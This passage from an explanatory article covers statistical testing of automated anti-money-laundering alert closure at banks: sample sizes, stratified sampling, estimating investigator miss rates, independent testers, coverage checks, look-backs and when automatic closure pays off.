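| 100 | 3.0% | 14,800 | 4.9% | 24,600 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5,000 | 1.7% | 8,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1,500 | 0.5% | 2,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 0.17% | 830 |

Reducing the limit by a factor of ten requires ten times as many investigations. If each takes two hours, a sample of 300 would take one person 600 hours, or about four months, and a sample of 3,000 would take more than three years.

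A sample with a few misses also leaves a wide range of plausible miss rates. If investigators with perfect judgement find three misses among 300 alerts, the best estimate is 1 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent. The bank may have missed anywhere from about 1,000 to 14,500 cases.

### Groups that an average hides

Merrill's high yields were in certain groups. A simple random sample can miss such a group completely if it is small.

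Suppose 10,000 of the 500,000 closures involve a new payment service, and 8 percent of those closures are wrong, compared with 0.02 percent of the other 490,000. The bank has then missed about 900 cases, 800 of them from the new service. But a random sample of 300 closures would contain only about six from that service, and there is a 58 percent chance that it would contain no missed cases.

In a stratified sample, the bank divides the alerts into groups, which might be based on score, the rule that closed them, country or type of customer, and samples each group separately. If it samples 150 alerts from the new service and 150 from everything else, it should find about 12 misses among the alerts from the new service. The chance of finding none among them is less than one in 100,000.

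The bank has to weight the results by the size of each group. With 12 misses in the new service and none elsewhere, the overall estimate is

(10,000 × 0.08 + 490,000 × 0) / 500,000 = 0.0016

or 0.16 percent, which is 800 missed cases. Simply dividing 12 by 300 would give 4 percent, or 20,000 cases, because the sample deliberately contains far too many alerts from the new service.

The disadvantage is that only 150 alerts now represent the other 490,000. The upper limit for that larger group is 2 percent, or about 9,700 cases. A bank worried about both groups needs a larger sample.

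Sampling by score can also show whether the threshold is in the right place. If the score works, the yield should fall steadily as the score falls. If alerts scoring 15 to 19 have a higher yield than those scoring 20 to 24, lowering the threshold to 15 would catch the missed cases but add a lot of other work. It may be better to find out which alerts cause the reversal and give those more points.

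### How many cases the testers miss

The 60 percent in the earlier calculation is an assumption, but a bank can estimate its own figure by planting test cases or by having two investigators examine the same alerts without seeing each other's decisions.

Suppose the first investigator finds 12 reportable alerts, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 60 percent. If 12 alerts are 60 percent of the total, there are about 20 reportable alerts. Together the investigators found 16 different ones, so there are probably about four that neither found.

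This method assumes that the investigators miss different cases. In practice, both will tend to miss the hardest ones, such as a scheme whose only public trace is in Georgian, so the true catch rate is probably lower than the estimate. The method also needs a fair number of findings, so alerts near the threshold are more suitable than a purely random sample, which may contain none.

A language model can help gather the evidence, but an agent that closed an alert shouldn't judge whether closing it was correct. Using a different model as the judge helps only modestly, because models tend to fail on the same cases, as they did in Bretton's benchmark.

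### Who should run the test

The people who set the threshold, the vendor that sold the software, and any manager who would have to hire staff to handle more alerts all have a reason to hope the test finds nothing. Someone outside these groups should draw the sample and report the results.

An outside consultant may not be independent either, since the bank pays the fee. The OCC tries to limit this problem in the Bank of America order. The bank must submit each consultant's name, qualifications and contract terms for approval. The consultants must send their reports, including drafts, to the OCC and the bank at the same time, which makes it harder for the bank to get an embarrassing finding removed. If the bank rejects a consultant's recommendation to file a SAR, the final report must list the case and the bank's reasons.

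Independent testing doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the results. Merrill and Bank of America had years of sampling data but did not change the threshold. A bank can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand what result will lead to a change. It might require a new threshold within 60 days if any unread group of alerts has a higher yield than the weakest group that analysts investigate. The OCC's order requires Bank of America's board to receive written reports on each monitoring deficiency that let potentially suspicious activity escape review, how the bank corrected it, and the test confirming that the correction worked.

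### Activity that never raised an alert

Sampling closed alerts can't reveal payments that never triggered an alert. The monitoring system may have no rule for those payments, or may never have received data on them. The OCC therefore also requires Bank of America to have someone independent check that its systems capture all the accounts and transactions they are meant to cover.

The simplest version of this check compares transfer counts. If the payment ledger shows a million transfers on Tuesday and the monitoring system received 940,000, the system did not examine the other 60,000. The bank should also compare total values, because a few very large payments could be missing from an otherwise complete file.

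Name screening needs similar checks. OFAC's settlement with Bank of America covers 475 apparent sanctions violations. Some occurred because poorly calibrated screening let people on sanctions lists make payments and withdraw money. Others occurred because the bank was slow to update its lists. A bank can test for both problems by running recent list entries, with their alternative spellings, through its software and checking which ones raise an alert.

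Inquiries from outside the bank provide another test because they don't depend on its monitoring. Suppose police inquiries lead a bank to 80 customers whose activity it should have reported. Its records show that the software sent 20 for investigation, left 25 below the threshold and raised no alert on 35. Lowering the threshold could have caught at most 25 more. To catch the other 35, the bank needs better rules or better data. Customers found this way aren't a random sample, since the police already knew about them, but finding them costs the bank nothing and their cases often involve serious crime.

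### Testing again after a change

A good test result can go out of date quickly. Community Federal's rules may have suited the bank in 2020, before its payment business grew. A bank should test again when it adds a product, enters a new country, changes a rule or retrains a model. A vendor's update also counts as a change, even if nobody at the bank asked for it.

The easiest check is to run old alerts that led to SARs through the new version. If the new version closes 15 out of 500, investigators can find out why before the bank puts it into use. But the set contains only alerts that the old version caught, so the check can't find cases that both versions miss.

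The bank can also run the new version alongside the old one for a month without letting it close any alerts. Suppose the two agree on most alerts, but the new version would close 20,000 that the old one sends to analysts. Any new errors of this kind will be among those 20,000, so a sample of 300 from them is much more useful than 300 from the whole queue. Analysts are already reviewing these alerts, which saves some of the work.

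Launderers can change their methods even if nothing changes at the bank. A criminal who discovers that the software ignores transfers below a certain size will make smaller ones. If analysts reviewed a small random sample of the alerts that the software would have closed each month, they would eventually find some of these transfers. The bank could also use the analysts' decisions to train the software, which otherwise has no human decisions on these alerts to learn from.

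### Look-backs

A sample lets the bank estimate how many cases it missed but identifies only a few of them. To find the rest, the bank needs to do a look-back through its old alerts or transactions.

Banks can rarely review every alert. At fifty minutes each, 500,000 alerts would take about 240 people a year. But in the stratified example, most of the missed cases came from the 10,000 alerts on the new payment service. Five people could review those in a year, and if they caught 60 percent of the 800 missed cases, the bank would file 480 late reports.

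The Bank of America order follows a similar sequence. A consultant first examines whether the monitoring system's thresholds and rules now work, and the findings then shape the look-back. The look-back also covers cases where the bank identified suspicious activity but didn't adequately support its decision not to file, and it includes a check of old SARs for errors. At Community Federal, too, the OCC may extend the look-back to more subjects or a longer period depending on what the consultant finds, which gives the bank a reason to choose a sensible scope from the start.

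Bank of America and Merrill went back and reviewed groups that had been below the threshold, and Merrill filed numerous SARs as a result. The SEC took this into account when it accepted the settlement. Late reports are less useful because the money has usually been moved and witnesses forget. They can still help if the customer is still active or investigators are working on a connected case.

The yield in a look-back is weak evidence about the alerts outside it, because the bank chose the group that looked worst. If reviewers find that 5 percent of the payment service alerts were reportable, the bank cannot assume the same rate for the remaining 490,000.

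### When automatic closure is worth it

If software can safely remove the most harmless alerts, the bank may find more laundering than it would by having a person read every alert. Analysts who have to get through thousands of harmless alerts have less time for the suspicious ones.

Whether it does depends largely on how many of the alerts that the software closes are reportable. Imagine a bank with 100,000 alerts, of which 4,000 are reportable. Analysts spend fifty minutes on each alert and catch 60 percent of the reportable ones. The bank then lets software close 60,000 alerts, which frees 50,000 hours. If analysts spend all that time on the other 40,000, they have a little over two hours for each. Suppose the extra time raises their catch rate to 65 percent.

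| | Yield of closed alerts 0.1% | Yield of closed alerts 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable alerts that the software closes | 60 | 600 |
| Reports lost, because analysts would have caught 60% of these | 36 | 360 |
| Reportable alerts left for analysts | 3,940 | 3,400 |
| Reports gained from the higher catch rate | 197 | 170 |
| Net change in reports | +161 | −190 |

The same policy helps at a yield of 0.1 percent and does harm at 1 percent. A clean sample of 300 is too small to distinguish these two situations, especially if the investigators miss some cases. In this example, the bank breaks even at a yield of about 0.5 percent. If its investigators catch 60 percent of cases, the bank would need a clean sample of about 1,000 to be reasonably confident that the yield is no higher than 0.5 percent. Reviewing these alerts at two hours each would take 2,000 hours, or 4 percent of the time that automatic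 closure saves.

The benefit disappears if the bank uses the software to employ fewer analysts. The 36 or 360 reports would still be lost, and nobody would have more time to find others. A bank that says automatic closure improves its investigations should be able to show that its analysts spent the saved hours investigating.
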